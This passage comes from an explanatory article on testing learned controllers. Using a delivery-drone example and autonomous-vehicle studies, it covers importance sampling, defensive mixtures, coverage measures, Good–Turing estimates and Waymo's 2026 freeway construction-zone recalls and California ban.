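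Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underestimating the failure rate when the number of tests is limited. They expect their predictor to usually overstate the danger, which is the safer error, because it learns from weaker versions of the controller, but this does not help with a weakness that only the finished version has.

The tester can also replace the square root with another power of the predicted chance. A fourth root, for example, would raise the share of tests in strong gusts from 0.3% to 1.9%. This would make the method less sensitive to predictions that are too low, although a predicted chance of zero would stay zero under any positive power.

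Even if the predictor makes no errors, an optimiser can leave out strong gusts because it may keep returning the same crash in an extreme gust.

### Partial remedies

Drawing some tests from the nominal distribution, which statisticians call defensive importance sampling, protects against errors in the surrogate. If half of the drone's 24,000 landings drew their weather from that distribution, about 119 would meet strong gusts and about six of those would crash. The chance of seeing no such crash would be about one in 400.

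With 1,000 landings, the protection mostly disappears. Five would meet strong gusts, and there would be a 78% chance that none of those five crashed. For failures that the surrogate misses, the mixture is equivalent to random testing with half the budget. If those failures happen at rate r, the 3/P rule becomes 6/r, or about 12,000 landings for the strong gusts. A missed failure that occurs once in 110,000 landings would require 660,000 landings.

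Yang and colleagues state that such a mixture guarantees 100% coverage of failure states with probability one. This is true if testing never ends, and only for states with nonzero probability under p(x). If a tester runs 150,000 tests and draws 20% of them from the nominal distribution, those draws have about a 3% chance of finding a state that occurs once in a million.

A separate random test can reveal a bad estimate. In 24,000 ordinary landings, the drone would crash about 16 times, whereas the faulty estimate of 0.00019 implies between four and five crashes. Under the rule that Uesato and colleagues suggest, the tester would then discard the weighted estimate and use the random one. But if the drone crashed once in 110,000 landings, the random test would have an 80% chance of producing no crashes, in which case the tester would fall back on the weighted estimate without having checked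 it.

The predictor can also direct tests towards unfamiliar conditions. For their humanoid, Uesato and colleagues used a network that compares each starting posture with similar postures in the training records. It predicts a higher chance of failure when there are few similar postures. If the drone's training records contained no heavy parcels, such a predictor would select landings with heavy parcels for testing, even though no earlier version had crashed with one.

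Familiar conditions can also be dangerous. The records may contain thousands of strong gusts that earlier versions of the drone survived, so a strong gust would look familiar even if the finished version had become worse at handling it. Xu and colleagues found many failures of this kind. Novelty also depends on which features the network compares, so a network might treat the vehicle positions that triggered Autoware's roundabout fault as near-copies of safe ones.

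These remedies only determine which simulated landings to run, so they cannot add ice to a simulator that doesn't model it, correct a weather model that gives hail zero probability, or change the definition of a failure.

### Failures in routine conditions

A search for hard conditions can miss faults that appear only in easy ones. In their test of basic driving skills, Liu and colleagues assign zero risk to cut-ins that need little or no response, so their program never selects them. The 2025 version sets this threshold from human braking in recorded cut-ins, and excludes roughly the cases that need no harder braking than the mildest fifth of that braking. A car that swerved only when another vehicle merged gently far ahead could therefore pass every case. The team's continuous laps, in which most traffic behaves normally, could reveal such a fault.

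Both versions of the study argue that testers should not concentrate on extremes. They cite the finding that over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes involve no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They attribute it to Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, which compares 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with about 35,000 of human-driven ones.

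The main text of that article does not contain the 90% figure. It reports that about 5% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at work zones or places affected by an earlier incident, such as a spilled load, and that 1.8% resulted from inattention or poor driving. Subtracting both from 100% leaves about 93%, which may be where the claim comes from.

If so, it is weak evidence about learned controllers. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved Level 2 systems, which assist a human driver who must keep watching the road. The other 1,099 involved Level 4 vehicles, which can drive themselves within set conditions, but a person was sometimes driving those too. In 67 crashes, a Level 4 vehicle hit a human-driven one from behind, and a person was driving the Level 4 vehicle in 72% of those crashes.

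The 93% also depends on what counts as unusual. Rain was present in 11% of the automated vehicles' crashes, so counting rain as unusual could lower the figure to 82%. The 1.8% for inattention, compared with 19.8% for human drivers, is also hard to interpret because inattention describes human error. A computer that misjudged a gap might not be counted in that category.

Human drivers also crash mostly in ordinary places, with only 1.3% of their crashes happening at work zones or the sites of earlier incidents. The 5% for automated vehicles appears much higher, but the difference may come mainly from driver assistance (Level 2), which people often use on highways. Abdel-Aty and Ding report that the share is 7.48% higher for Level 2 than for Level 4. If they mean percentage points, the shares are about 9% for Level 2 and 1.4% for Level 4, and the Level 4 share is close to the human one.

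Ordinary miles can account for a large share of crashes without being the riskiest. If work zones and earlier incidents accounted for 1% of driving and 5% of crashes, a mile there would be about five times as dangerous as a mile elsewhere. A tester looking for weaknesses would therefore have good reason to start with the work zones, but estimating the total crash rate requires including the ordinary miles too.

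The article suggests that some everyday conditions deserve attention. The researchers matched each of 548 Level 4 crashes with five human crashes at similar places and times. The odds that a crash involved a Level 4 vehicle were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 10.8, and about twice as high during turns. The researchers suggest that changing light may cause sensor errors. But only 3.5% of all the automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of human drivers' crashes, so the dawn and dusk result depends heavily on the matching.

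Known faults are a better argument for testing routine driving. Autoware stopped in a junction for a vehicle that had a red light, and Waymo's school-bus fault appeared on ordinary streets. Neither fault required extreme weather or a reckless driver.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into work zones during 2026, even though work zones are a familiar hazard. According to Quartz (2026), the first incident happened in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more happened there on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove around traffic cones and through lanes where construction was under way.

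Waymo paused freeway rides in May and decided on a recall on 8 June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons why a car would enter a freeway construction zone. It might fail to recognise the zone, or wrongly prioritise avoiding other freeway hazards. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, according to the recall listing *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The update was supposed to detect closed zones and keep cars from entering them.

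Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo later resumed freeway service. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November.

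Waymo then announced two more recalls over closed freeway lanes and traffic directed by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

The company said that the Route 101 encounters caused no collisions or injuries. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department as saying the cars still posed an "imminent hazard" because workers, vehicles and equipment were in the closed zones. A tester who counted only collisions would have passed each of these drives.

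Many researchers measure safety only by counting collisions. Li and colleagues note that some test methods define safety as the absence of collisions, while others include traffic violations. The experiments at Mcity used crashes as their measure. In simulations by Nascimento and colleagues, a drift error in the perceived distance of other vehicles significantly reduced the smallest gap between vehicles without significantly raising the odds of a collision, so counting only collisions would have missed this loss of safety.

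A tester could also leave out closures altogether. Li and colleagues exclude temporary construction sites from the normal operating conditions they define for their tests. This limit is reasonable for a study of basic driving, but a company whose cars use freeways has to test closures elsewhere in its programme.

Little is public about how Waymo tested for closures. The company has published the outline of its safety argument, which covers hazards from the vehicle's design, behaviour and operation in service. Liu and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the details of such companies' testing protocols are largely inaccessible. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Waymo simulated closures like these before April, how often it did so, whether entering one counted as a failure, or which tests the June update had to pass. Without that information, they cannot say which of the six ways of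 missing a condition applies.

The company already knew about the condition, having described the fault to the regulator five months earlier, so ignorance cannot explain what happened in November. The cars may have met a kind of closure that the June update did not handle, or the update may have worked less reliably than its tests suggested.

To lift the restriction, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Under the 3/P rule, for example, showing with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures would take about 3,000 varied closures without a mistake. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, but its cars would take a long time to come across that many closures by chance.

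### Measuring coverage

Practitioners want a way to show that their tests are complete. At the automotive company Song and colleagues studied, six of the twelve challenges staff listed concerned completeness, including how to measure coverage and how much testing is enough. The researchers then searched for work on completeness for systems in which a single network does all the driving, and found only one relevant paper among 159. In a parallel search on how to test such systems, they found 16 relevant papers, all about generating dangerous scenes.

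Testers can measure coverage in several ways, each of which compares the tests with a different reference:

| Measure | Reference | How it can miss a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known crash types | Crashes by human drivers | The controller fails in a way that people do not |
| Combinatorial coverage | The tester's list of conditions | The list omits a condition |
| Similarity to random-test failures | A long random test in the same simulator | The simulator cannot produce the condition |
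| Estimate of unseen failure types | The failures found so far | The search keeps returning one type |

The 14 situations in the basic-skills test by Liu and colleagues represent 71.5% of crashes in comparable urban driving. A tester can use this comparison to find common crashes that the set leaves out. But the figure is based on crashes by human drivers, so it may not reflect failures that are rare among people. Autoware, for example, stopped in a roundabout because it could not work out a new route, which few people would do.

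Combinatorial coverage measures how many combinations of conditions the tests include. Suppose the drone's tester lists ten conditions, such as wind, rain and parcel weight, with three settings each. These settings form 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete combinations, too many for flight tests. But the ten conditions form only 45 pairs, each with nine combinations of settings, which makes 405 pairwise combinations in total. Every test includes 45 of these, and about fifteen well-chosen tests can include them all.

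Testing pairs of conditions is useful because some faults appear only when two conditions occur together. Waymo's flooded-lane fault affected faster roads, so a tester who tried floods only on slow streets and fast roads only when dry would have covered both conditions and still missed the fault. One of the causes given for the construction-zone fault also requires two conditions, a closure and another hazard nearby that the car is avoiding, so testing a closed lane on an otherwise empty freeway might not have revealed it.

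The tests can still miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions have particular settings. Any three conditions have 27 combinations of settings, and each test includes one of them, so fifteen tests can cover at most 56%. Covering every combination for every set of three conditions takes more tests, and those could still miss a fault that depends on four.

Each setting also stands for a range of values. If "strong gust" covers everything from 10 to 15 metres per second, a tester who tries 12 will count the whole range as covered, even though the drone may still crash at 11. Li and colleagues make a similar objection to coverage measures for driving systems. These measures assume that a car that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it if it started from any point along the way. For example, if a car merges safely when the test starts 100 metres before a junction, it should also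 merge safely when the test starts at 50 metres, at the speed it had there. Most of the eight autopilots they tested did not behave this consistently, so passing one test could be weak evidence that an autopilot would pass similar ones.

Statisticians have a way of estimating how much remains unseen without a list of conditions. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the types that have appeared exactly once:

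chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ s/n

Here n is the number of failures collected, and s is the number of types that appear only once among them. Suppose the drone's tester sorts 100 failures into types, and five types appear only once. The next failure has about a 5% chance of being a new type. Multiplying that chance by the failure rate of 0.000685 gives about 34 failures of unseen types per million landings.

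The estimate requires failures drawn at random from the failure distribution. Collecting 100 that way would take the drone about 146,000 ordinary landings. Failures from a search are easier to get, but using them can make the estimate meaningless. The standard search by Corso, Du and colleagues found 25 failures, all of one type, so the formula would put the chance of finding a new type at zero. Their other search found two more types.

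The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts the failures. It is 100% if every crash with a slightly different path counts as a new type, because s then equals n, and zero if all crashes count as the same type.

Even with random failures and sensible types, the estimate covers only conditions the simulator can produce. To include others, the tester would have to apply the same method to real use. Suppose engineers classify the conditions in 10,000 real landings and find three that occurred only once. The chance that the next landing involves a condition they have never seen is then about 3 in 10,000. If the drone always crashed in such conditions, they would add 0.0003 to its failure rate, increasing the simulator's estimate of 0.000685 by nearly half.

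This estimate still does not show that a list of conditions is complete. The engineers can count a condition as new only if their records distinguish it from the others, so ice on the rotors would go uncounted if nobody inspected them. The estimate also holds only if future landings resemble past ones, so it would not cover a move to a colder city. Even where it applies, it gives the total probability of the unseen conditions without identifying any of them, so a tester cannot build a test from it.
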